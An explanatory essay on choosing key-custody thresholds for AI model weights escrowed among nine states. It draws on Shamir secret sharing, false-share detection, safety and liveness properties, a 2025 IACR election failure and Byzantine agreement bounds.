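# Byzantine fault tolerance, quorum intersection and the choice of key-custody thresholds for escrowed AI weights

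## Escrowed weights and keys split among states

A weight escrow keeps an AI model's weights encrypted and opens them only under conditions that its members have agreed. Here, several states each hold a piece of the decryption key, and a set number of them, the threshold, must combine their pieces before anyone can read the weights. A low threshold lets a few states acting in bad faith open the weights by themselves, while a high one lets a few states that refuse or have dropped out of contact block the others from opening them. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied the closely related question of how many machines in a group can send false messages or stop responding before the others can no longer act together reliably. They have exact answers, but only some of these apply to a key split among states.

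The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine what the model does. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, treats weights as especially worth protecting because they embody the computing, the collected and processed data, and the algorithmic refinements that make a model expensive. In some cases, a thief who copies the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Weights are stored as a file, and nobody can recall a copy once it is made. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their weights when they publish them.

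Most users of an AI model have no copy of its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, so they keep access only as long as both the developer and its government allow it.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly that access can end. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government directed the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide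 on 1 July.

The US government had acted over a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its dispute was with an American company, but that gave other states little reassurance. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that Washington had cut off its allies as collateral damage of domestic policy, without seriously considering the effect on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses the episode alongside US licensing of chips and chip-making equipment, and warns that a country that depends on foreign models may remain formally sovereign but lose practical control over infrastructure central to its defence, health and industry.

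An escrow partly addresses this fear. If encrypted copies of the weights sit in several countries and the key exists only in pieces, no single government can block a state that depends on the model from obtaining the weights. The developer's home state is also protected, since none of its partners can decrypt the weights alone. However, a state that obtains the weights still needs data centres to run them.

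### How to split a key

The standard method for splitting a key comes from Shamir (1979), *How to Share a Secret*, which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open and each of the other six can. Nine states that wanted any six of them to be able to open a cabinet would need 126 locks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

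Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial curve instead of padlocks. It divides a secret into *n* pieces so that the secret is easy to compute from any *m* of them, while *m* − 1 or fewer leave every possible value equally likely. (Shamir writes *k* for *m*.) Each piece is called a key share, and the whole is called an *m*-of-*n* threshold scheme.

The idea relies on the fact that *m* points determine a polynomial of degree at most *m* − 1. Two points determine a straight line, for example, and three determine a parabola. One point is not enough to determine a line, because lines of every slope pass through it. To set a threshold of *m*, a dealer makes the secret the constant term of such a polynomial, which is its value at *x* = 0, and chooses the other coefficients at random. The dealer then gives each of the *n* members one of the polynomial's values at *x* = 1, 2, …, *n*.

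The dealer does all this arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Division still works, and because there are finitely many values, one can count exactly how many secrets remain possible. The prime must be larger than the secret, and also larger than *n* so that there are enough distinct values of *x*.

CS 70's *Note 8* (2026), from an undergraduate mathematics course at Berkeley, works through a case small enough to check by hand. The prime is 7, the secret is 1, and the dealer wants any three of five people to be able to recover it. The random draw gives the parabola

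P(x) = 3x² + 5x + 1.

At *x* = 1 this comes to 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the first person's share is 2. The other four shares are 2, 1, 6 and 3.

Suppose persons 3, 4 and 5 meet, with shares 1, 6 and 3. To find the value at zero, which is the secret, they multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is present, and add up the results. The multiplier for person *i* is the product, over every other person *j* present, of (0 − *j*)/(*i* − *j*). For person 3 that is (−4)(−5) divided by (−1)(−2), or 10, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The other two multipliers both reduce to 6. The sum is 3·1 + 6·6 + 6·3 = 57, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the secret is 1.

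Now suppose only persons 1 and 5 meet, with shares 2 and 3. For each of the seven possible secrets there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most two that passes through both their points:

| Possible secret | Polynomial that fits both shares | Share person 3 would then hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 6 |
| 1 | 3x² + 5x + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6x² + x + 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2x² + 4x + 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5x² + 4 | 0 |
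| 5 | x² + 3x + 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4x² + 6x + 6 | 4 |

The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, so all seven rows are equally likely. Two people who pool their shares have a one-in-seven chance of guessing the secret, the same as someone with no share. A third share leaves only one possible row. The plain scheme does not detect false shares. If person 3 lies and submits 5 instead of 1, the table shows that the three will compute the secret as 3, and they cannot tell from the calculation that it is wrong.

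For nine states and a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five. Encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long, so the prime has to exceed 2²⁵⁶. Five states that pool their shares cannot rule out any possible key.

The states split the key and keep the file of weights whole because each share in Shamir's scheme is about as large as the secret. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, so nine shares would fill eighteen, while a 256-bit key fits in 32 bytes. Shamir recommends encrypting the data in the ordinary way and then splitting the key, since encrypting the key as well would only produce another key to guard. All nine countries can then hold a copy of the encrypted file, and probably should, because a state with the only copy could block the others however many key shares they had.

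Some risks remain whatever threshold is chosen. Five shares reveal nothing about the key, but anyone who has the encrypted file can still try to break the cipher. Whoever generates the key, encrypts the weights and deals out the shares could also secretly keep a copy, which no threshold prevents. Gradual theft of shares is easier to counter. Shamir notes that the dealer can issue new shares of the same key by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero, after which old and new shares cannot be combined to recover the key.

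### Handing over the key or running the model together

One of Shamir's examples is a company whose cheques need three executives' approval. A signing device reads the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the company's signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Each cheque therefore needs separate approval, provided that the device actually destroys the key.

If an escrow releases the rebuilt key itself, the recipient can decrypt the weights and keep a copy that no later vote can get back. Six states that agree to this have therefore agreed to every future use of the weights, including uses they would have refused if asked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out two options for a US-led allied project. Users in member states could query the model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights.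 The second option has the advantage that those bodies could adapt the model to particular uses and run it close to their own users.

The alternative to handing over the key is to require the states to cooperate each time the model runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and describes several ways to do it, mainly splitting the model, computing on encrypted or secret-shared weights, and using secure hardware. These methods differ greatly in overhead and in how much protection they provide.

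*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party a different part of the model. In its illustration, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice passes the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation, so neither can run the model alone. This adds little computation, but the protection is weaker than cryptography provides, because Bob might train a replacement for the missing layer. Martic and colleagues measured that risk as the expected computation needed to retrain by the fastest available method, divided by the computation used in the original training. The ratio is near 1 if Bob's part saves him almost no computation, and near 0 if he can complete the model with almost none. They wiped layers from image classifiers and game-playing agents and retrained them.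 The number of missing parameters mattered less than their type and location, and the game-playing agents were harder to complete. Their figures are upper bounds, since an attacker may know a faster method than the ones they tried.

Splitting the model also works badly with a threshold. If nine states each hold a different part, all nine must join every run, and any one of them can stop it. To let any six run the model, the states would have to return to the padlock scheme, cutting the model into 126 parts and giving each part to four states. Any five states would then have to retrain only the one part they lack.

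Multi-party computation gives a much stronger guarantee. Each weight stays split into shares, and the states calculate on the shares without reassembling the weights. Shamir's polynomials show why this is possible. If two numbers are each shared by a polynomial, and every state adds its two shares, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder and requires the states to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces.

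Running a model this way is very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, reports about five minutes per token for PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 400-token answer takes some 33 hours, and the model is far smaller than any that states would put in escrow. PUMA also works under easier conditions than an escrow among nine states would. It involves only three parties and assumes that all of them follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they see, whereas the escrow must handle members that break the protocol. Adding parties also increases the delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports one case, in tests on small neural networks, in which the delay rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 with four, not counting the time messages take to cross a network.

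Secure hardware is the fast option. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running while hiding the data inside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put the performance overhead below 7 per cent. The states could agree on a program that decrypts the weights only inside such chips and only after six of them have approved the session. But the chips must be located in some state's territory, and a government with physical possession of a chip can try to break it open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that encrypting weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them would probably not survive physical attack without substantial hardening. Hardware that did survive could directly address the fear of a cut-off. *International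 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer could irrevocably share a model with other states' devices, letting those states use it in private but never extract the weights.

The failures a threshold has to withstand depend on whether the states hand over the key or run the model jointly. If they hand over the key, six states need to assemble only once, but a wrongful opening is permanent. If they run the model jointly, they can withdraw their consent later, but six of them must be present for every session, so a state that is out of reach for a month leaves fewer states available for every session that month.

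### Nine founding states

The most concrete proposal for a weight escrow among states comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published on 26 January 2026, sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that ran the early communications satellites.

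The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Other countries, including China, could join later as non-founding members. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

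The plan describes the escrow in a single line. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, distribute parts to each founding member, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founding members (six of nine) agree. It is unclear whether the "parts" are parts of the weights or of the key. However, a footnote suggests Shamir's scheme "or a similar method", and the natural way to use that scheme is to split the key. The full footnote appears in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. MacAskill does not specify where the decrypted weights would go, so the proposal allows either handing over the key or running the model jointly.

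MacAskill says the purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. With six of nine key shares needed, the United States would have to win over five partners to decrypt the weights, while the other eight would have more than enough shares to decrypt them without it. This protects the weights only if they are still encrypted when the United States defects. If the project is already running the model in American data centres with the weights decrypted in ordinary memory, whoever seizes the buildings may not need the key.

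MacAskill gives a reason for encrypting the weights but none for setting the threshold at two thirds. He may have carried the fraction over from the plan's rule for major decisions, which require a two-thirds majority of votes weighted by each member's equity. A two-thirds bound is also well known in fault-tolerance theory, but he does not derive his threshold from it, and whether two thirds is right for an escrow is a separate question. The choice of six still has to be justified. This is not a criticism of the note, which MacAskill offers as work in progress and describes as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

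The number of states that hold a key share is *n*, and the number that must cooperate to rebuild the key is *m*. For the nine founding members, *n* = 9 and *m* = 6. The number of dishonest states is *d*, and the number of absent states is *a*. A dishonest state may do anything, including passing its key share to an outsider, handing in a false one, telling different partners different things, or promising to cooperate and then withholding its share. An absent state never lies or leaks, but it contributes nothing, perhaps because a fire destroyed its key share or a war cut its communications. No state belongs to both groups, so *n* − *d* − *a* states are honest and within reach. If two of the nine founding members are dishonest and a third is absent, then *d* = 2, *a* = 1, and six honest, reachable states remain.

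## Safety and liveness: keeping the weights shut and being able to open them

An escrow must keep the weights closed to any group smaller than the threshold and open them once its members agree that an opening is due. Most concurrent systems have both kinds of requirement, and the two need different methods of proof. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called them safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

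In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. If only the producer ever gets a turn, it fills the buffer and then waits, so the program stays safe but no message reaches the consumer. Lamport has to exclude such runs before proving any liveness property. Similarly, nine states that do nothing keep the escrowed weights perfectly secret, but enough of those states must act for the weights to be opened.

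Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Algorithms* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2016) repeats folklore from its field that anyone can design a safe algorithm by having it do nothing. For example, a database that never commits a transaction never commits two in the wrong order. The states in an escrow could likewise guarantee secrecy by destroying all their key shares, or guarantee access by publishing the key.

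*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of snapshots, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of snapshots, so it is never too late for the required event to occur. The paper also proves that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

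Under these definitions, a promise to open the weights eventually is a liveness property, because the members can still keep it however long they have waited. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the members promise to open the weights within 30 days of a valid request and the weights are still closed on the thirty-first day, they have broken the promise, and opening the weights later cannot undo that.

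For the escrow, secrecy is a safety property: the dishonest states never rebuild the key by themselves. Availability, in its basic form, is a liveness property: when the honest states agree that an opening is due, those within reach can eventually rebuild the key, whatever the dishonest states do. (The members must also never issue contradictory orders, which limits the threshold in a different way.)

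An escrow can stay shut after a request to open it and still count as available. Shamir observed that a suitable threshold gives a large enough majority the authority to act and a large enough minority the power to block it. With a threshold of six out of nine, any four states can block an opening. If those four are honest and believe the opening would be a mistake, the escrow is working as intended when they block it.

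### Which thresholds provide both

Suppose the designers want the escrow to withstand up to *d* dishonest states and up to *a* absent ones. The dishonest states can pool their shares, and *d* shares must not be enough to rebuild the key, so the threshold has to be at least *d* + 1. They can also withhold their shares when the honest states want to open the weights. The absent states contribute nothing either, so the honest states can count on only *n* − *d* − *a* shares, and the threshold can be no higher than that. Together the two limits give

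d + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − d − a.

Some threshold satisfies both limits only if *d* + 1 is no greater than *n* − *d* − *a*, which rearranges to

n ≥ 2d + a + 1.

Dishonest states count twice because the holder of a key share can copy it. A dishonest state can give a copy to its conspirators and then refuse to take part when the honest states want to open the weights. Its share then helps a wrongful opening and is missing from a rightful one. Each additional dishonest state therefore raises the lower limit by one and reduces the upper limit by one. An absent state reduces only the upper limit, since it never leaks its share. If a spy copies the share of an honest state that is still within reach, only the lower limit changes, rising by one.

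Shamir recommended a threshold *m* of just over half the *n* shares, with *n* = 2*m* − 1, which gives a threshold of five for nine states. The group can then recover the key after losing four shares, while an opponent with four of the remaining five cannot. Shamir treated lost and exposed shares as separate problems, but a dishonest state can cause both by withholding its share from the group and giving it to an opponent. By the range above, a five-of-nine threshold withstands four dishonest states if the other five are all present.

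The two limits also appear in ordinary fault-tolerant programs. Konnov and colleagues describe a broadcast protocol for *n* processes, of which up to *t* may be faulty. A process passes on a message after *t* + 1 others have sent it, because at least one of those must be correct. It accepts the message after *n* − *t* have sent it, because if it waited for more, the faulty processes could block progress by staying silent. The protocol can use a different number at each step, but a key has only one threshold, which must be high enough to stop the dishonest states and low enough for the honest ones to reach.

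For nine states, of which two may be dishonest and one absent, the lower limit is 3 and the upper limit is 9 − 2 − 1 = 6. Any threshold from three to six provides both secrecy and availability, but with different margins:

| Threshold | Honest states that the two dishonest ones must win over | Further absences the escrow can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |

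MacAskill's proposed threshold of six is at the top of this range and gives the most protection against a wrongful opening, since the two dishonest states would have to persuade or deceive four honest ones. But if a second honest state drops out of contact while the two dishonest states withhold their shares, the remaining five cannot open the weights. With a threshold of three, the escrow could survive three further absences, but the two dishonest states would need to persuade or deceive only one honest state.

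### False shares

A dishonest state can do more damage by submitting a false share than by withholding its share. Shamir's plain scheme does not detect false shares, and Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) proved in *On Secret Sharing Systems* that no threshold scheme can detect them if the group has only *m* shares and no share is longer than the secret.

The liar may even learn the real key while everyone else gets a wrong one. In the earlier example, where the prime is 7 and the secret is 1, suppose persons 1, 3 and 5 meet and person 3 submits 5 instead of 1. The multiplier for person 3's share in this group is 4. The lie adds 4 to the share and therefore 16 to the total, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, so the group computes the secret as 3. Person 3 knows the size of the lie and the multiplier, and can subtract 2 to get the true secret.

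Extra shares can reveal that a share is false. McEliece and Sarwate (1981), in *On Sharing Secrets and Reed-Solomon Codes*, pointed out that Shamir's scheme is closely related to a family of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover partly corrupted data. The decoding methods for those codes can therefore also recover a secret when some of the shares are false.

To see how many extra shares the states need, suppose that all the states except the absent ones submit a share, so that *n* − *a* arrive, and that *d* of these are false. The true polynomial passes through all the others, which is *n* − *a* − *d* shares. A wrong polynomial can meet the true one at no more than *m* − 1 points, so it passes through at most *m* − 1 true shares. If the liars coordinate, it may also pass through all *d* false ones. The true polynomial is certain to fit more shares than any wrong one only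 if *n* − *a* − *d* is greater than *m* − 1 + *d*, which is the same as

n − a ≥ m + 2d.

A false share hinders recovery as much as two missing shares, because the group loses a true share and needs another to outweigh the false one. With nine states, two dishonest and one absent, eight shares arrive and the condition becomes 8 ≥ *m* + 4, so the threshold *m* can be at most four. Secrecy still requires at least three, which leaves only three and four from the original range of three to six.

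With a threshold of six, two dishonest states could make a wrong key look better supported than the right one. They pick five of the six honest states and take a polynomial of degree five that equals zero at those states' positions. Each dishonest state adds the polynomial's value at its own position to its true share. The two false shares now lie on the same curve as the five honest ones, so seven of the eight shares give the wrong key and only six give the right one. The sixth honest state therefore looks like the liar. The dishonest states can do this without knowing anyone else's share.

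Better-designed shares help only up to a point. *Essentially Optimal Robust Secret Sharing* sets out known limits on recovering a secret when all the shares arrive but some are false. If liars may make up at least a third of the group but less than half, a scheme can make failure very unlikely but cannot rule it out. If they may make up half or more, recovery is impossible. These limits apply when the group has only the shares to work from.

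### How to recognise a false share

The states can get the full range back if they have an independent way to tell true shares from false ones. The simplest way is for the dealer to attach a digital signature to each share. A dishonest state can still withhold its share, but if it submits a different number, the others will see that the signature does not match. They then discard the false share and treat it as missing, which the original range already covers.

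Karnin and colleagues suggested checking the rebuilt key instead. The dealer applies a one-way function (a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse) to the key and publishes the result. Anyone who rebuilds a possible key can then apply the same function and see whether the results match.

If the check fails, the states can try other combinations of shares. With a threshold of six and eight shares submitted, there are 28 possible combinations. If at least six of the shares are true, one of these combinations must give the real key, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. The states then know the true polynomial, so they can work out what every share should have been and identify who submitted a false one.

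This method works only if the group is small. With 100 members and a threshold of 67, there would be about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations to try if every member submitted a share. Signed shares avoid this because members can check each one separately.

A fingerprint slightly weakens the mathematical guarantee. An attacker can test guesses against it, so secrecy depends on there being too many keys to try and on the fingerprint function being hard to reverse. Modern computers can find the 56-bit key in Karnin and colleagues' example by trying every possibility, but a 256-bit key has far too many possibilities to try.

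This concession matters little in a weight escrow, because anyone who has the encrypted weights can already test a guessed key by trying to decrypt them. Only the right key will produce a working model, so the encrypted file can itself serve as the fingerprint.

The states have to check the rebuilt number before announcing it, because otherwise a liar can use the subtraction described above to obtain the real key. A sealed device that collects the shares, tests the result and reveals nothing if the test fails would prevent this. With such checks, any threshold from three to six again works for nine states with two dishonest and one absent.

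### Whether a leak is worse than a stall

Alpern and Schneider's definitions suggest a reason to prefer a high threshold. A breach of secrecy is permanent, but if the escrow merely stalls, the members may still open it after a war ends, a communication link comes back or a new government changes its country's position.

This argument holds only while enough key shares survive. With a threshold of six out of nine, the states can lose three shares and still rebuild the key. If they lose a fourth, they can never open the weights, even if all the remaining holders cooperate. This is a safety failure in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it happens at an identifiable point and nobody can repair it. If no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, the states have lost the model and would have to train it again.

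An escrow therefore needs a second safety property besides secrecy: at least *m* usable shares must always exist. The states can maintain this by regularly checking that every share is intact and issuing a fresh set as soon as one is lost. They have to do this while six of them can still cooperate, because after a fourth loss the key can't be recovered.

Time also matters to a state that joined to secure its access, because a long delay is the harm the escrow was supposed to prevent. In June 2026, users outside the United States lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks. An escrow that took two months to open would not have helped them, even though it would have satisfied a promise to open eventually. If the agreement promises access by a certain date, missing that date is as irreversible as a leak, though the damage may be much smaller.

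The members may therefore disagree about the best threshold even if they agree on how many of them are likely to be dishonest or absent. A state that has its own advanced models loses little from a stall and may fear a leak most. A state that runs its hospitals on the escrowed model has more reason to accept some risk of a leak in return for dependable access.

### An election that nobody could count

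The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, had a threshold failure in its 2025 election. It used Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three. According to IACR (2025), this was meant to ensure that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

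One trustee then irretrievably lost a private key, which the association described as an honest mistake. The other two submitted their parts, but the system could not produce a tally. The association voided the election and began a new one with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run from 21 November until 20 December.

Because *n* and *m* were both 3, secrecy would hold even if two trustees were dishonest, but a single absent trustee was enough to lose availability. Heise's *WTF*, a news report on the incident, observed that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The system could fail without any misconduct, and waiting could not help because the loss was permanent.

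IACR announced that it would change to a two-of-three threshold and give the trustees a written procedure to follow before and during the election. With the new threshold, the election survives one lost key, but two trustees who collude can decrypt individual votes. The election can withstand one dishonest trustee or one absent trustee, but not both, because if one trustee withholds a key and another has lost one, the third cannot decrypt alone. Withstanding both requires a fourth trustee, by the condition *n* ≥ 2*d* + *a* + 1.

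If each trustee independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, a three-of-three system has about a 3 per cent chance of losing access to the weights. Moving to a two-of-three system reduces that to about 0.03 per cent, roughly a hundredfold.

The association could recover, after a delay and some embarrassment, because its members were able to vote again. States that lost the only key to a set of weights would have no such easy way to start over. The election shows that expert designers can concentrate on betrayal and leave no margin for an ordinary accident. It is only one case, though, and three individuals looking after their own keys are not much like nine governments with secure facilities and backup procedures.

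### What happens if the members do nothing

A threshold determines how many members must act, but the rules must also determine what happens if too few do. In a basic weight escrow, the weights then stay closed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the same question for AI chips that contain a processor enforcing rules agreed among states.

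In their basic design, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, so that chip owners cannot keep running an outdated version. If nobody has installed a new set by then, the chips lock down or fall back on a more restrictive baseline.

Expiry combined with unanimity gives every approver strong leverage, because any one of them could refuse to sign the next update and demand concessions as the deadline approached. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which an approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, which would shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

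Their remedy is to let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority or a single approver, renew the existing rules. Changing the rules would still require unanimity.

The number of signatures needed for an extension raises the same problem as a key threshold. If one is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. If too many are needed, a few approvers can withhold their signatures to make demands of the others. With three approvers, a majority is two, and Aarne and Petrie note that two of them could collude to block an extension and make demands of the third. The range derived above also shows that no number works if two of the three are dishonest. If one is dishonest and none are absent, two signatures is the only workable number.

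Nine states could use this arrangement if they kept the weights inside secure hardware. Six would have to approve the first opening. The model would then run for three months at a time, and any five states could renew the permission, a threshold within the range from three to six. With two dishonest states and one absent, six would remain, so renewal could survive one further absence. A state could also be out of contact for a few weeks partway through a period without interrupting anyone's access.

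The lower number for renewals would take some power away from the minority. Four states could block the first opening but could not stop the other five from renewing it, even if the four had since discovered a serious danger. The arrangement would also be useless if the states had already handed over the key.

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto. Advanced AI could affect the whole world, so one could argue that its development should stop unless every major party consents. They think a veto would be more feasible if the rules separated research chips from chips that run existing models. A deadlock would then stop the research chips, while the others continued under baseline rules that let states run existing models but not develop new ones.

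## Where the bound n ≥ 3f+1 comes from and what it assumes

If every state is within reach, nine states can set a threshold that withstands four dishonest ones, by the condition *n* ≥ 2*d* + *a* + 1. The best-known theorem about dishonest members is stricter. It requires

n ≥ 3f + 1,

where *f* is the largest number of faulty members that the group must survive, so nine members can survive only two. The theorem is stricter because it concerns a harder task. States that rebuild a key need only enough true shares, and they can check the result. In the theorem, the members have to reach the same decision by sending each other messages, while some of them may say one thing to one member and the opposite to another. The escrow's members face this task when they have to settle on a single order, such as to open the weights or to keep them closed.

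A faulty member of this kind may do anything, as a dishonest state might. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a story about generals that Lamport and two colleagues published in 1982.

### Three members, one of them faulty

The problem came up at the research institute SRI, where engineers were designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer to control aircraft. Several processors would do the same calculation and outvote any that failed. The vote works only if all the healthy processors start from the same inputs, such as the time or a sensor reading, and the designers at first assumed that simple majority voting could ensure this too. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that it could not, and that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 processors to survive *f* faulty ones. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that people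 had generally assumed until then that three processors could survive one fault.

With three processors, one faulty clock can keep the other two from agreeing on the time. Suppose each processor takes the middle of the three readings. A's clock shows 10 seconds past the minute and B's shows 12. C is faulty and reports 8 to A but 14 to B. A has the readings 8, 10 and 12 and settles on 10, while B has 10, 12 and 14 and settles on 12. If A and B then compare what C told them, they will find the contradiction, but neither can rule out that the other is misreporting what C said.

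Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this into a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals, who can communicate only by messenger, must all attack or all retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors. The problem reduces to one in which a commander sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

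- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

A group that can do this can also hold a vote, because each general can take a turn as commander and announce an opinion.

At first, the generals have only what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message is missing. But a sender can put anything in a message, including a false report of what another general said.

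Now suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". If the commander is loyal and told both lieutenants to attack, Lieutenant 2 is lying and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both.

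If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is in the same position, with an order to retreat and a report from Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "attack". As far as Lieutenant 2 can tell, the commander may be loyal and Lieutenant 1 may be lying, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things. Further messages do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep the two explanations indistinguishable.

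Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be very suspicious of this argument because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Its conclusion is correct, however, and *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) gives a short rigorous proof. Suppose a procedure works for a sender and two receivers, X and Y, when any one of the three is dishonest. It consists of three programs, one for each participant. Katz imagines connecting four programs in a ring: X's, Y's, and two copies of the sender's, one holding the order "closed" and the other "open". X exchanges messages with Y and the "closed" copy, and Y exchanges messages with X and the "open" copy. The two copies of the sender also exchange messages, each as if the other were a receiver. None of the four programs can detect that it is not in an ordinary group of three.

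One can interpret this ring in three ways:

- X and Y are honest, and a dishonest sender is running both copies of the sender's program. X and Y must therefore reach the same result.
- The sender is honest and holds the order "closed", X is honest, and a dishonest Y is running the other two programs. X must therefore end with "closed".
- The sender is honest and holds the order "open", Y is honest, and a dishonest X is running the other two programs. Y must therefore end with "open".

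The ring is the same each time, so X and Y would have to reach both the same result and opposite results, which means no such procedure can exist.

### From three members to any number

Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups by letting each general play several parts. Suppose a procedure let nine states always agree even if three of them were dishonest. Three generals could then use it by playing three states each, with the commander's three including the state that gives the order. At most one general is a traitor, so at most three roles misbehave, which the procedure can handle. The loyal generals' roles all reach the same decision, and the loyal generals carry it out. The three generals would then agree despite a traitor, which is impossible, so the procedure for nine states cannot exist.

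The same construction rules out every group of three to 3*f* members, because the three generals can divide the roles so that each plays at most *f*. For *f* = 3, the smallest group that could work has ten members.

With 3*f* + 1 members, agreement becomes possible. In the smallest case, a commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was, and each then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same result, even if the commander sent each of them something different. (They agree beforehand to retreat if there is no majority.)

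When there may be more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to report on each other's reports. The procedure takes *f* + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly with *f*. For nine members and two traitors, it needs three rounds and up to 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 messages, which computers can handle easily.

Asking only for rough agreement does not reduce the number of members needed. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who must attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time that a loyal commander names. If three generals could do this despite a traitor, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with a time of 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask what the other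 had decided and do the same, or retreat if the other was also undecided. The times of two loyal lieutenants differ by at most ten minutes, so they could not independently reach opposite decisions. Since three generals cannot reach exact agreement with a traitor among them, they cannot reach rough agreement either.

### What signatures change

All these results rely on a traitor's ability to misreport what others said, which digital signatures remove. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can verify a signature. Traitors may still sign for one another.

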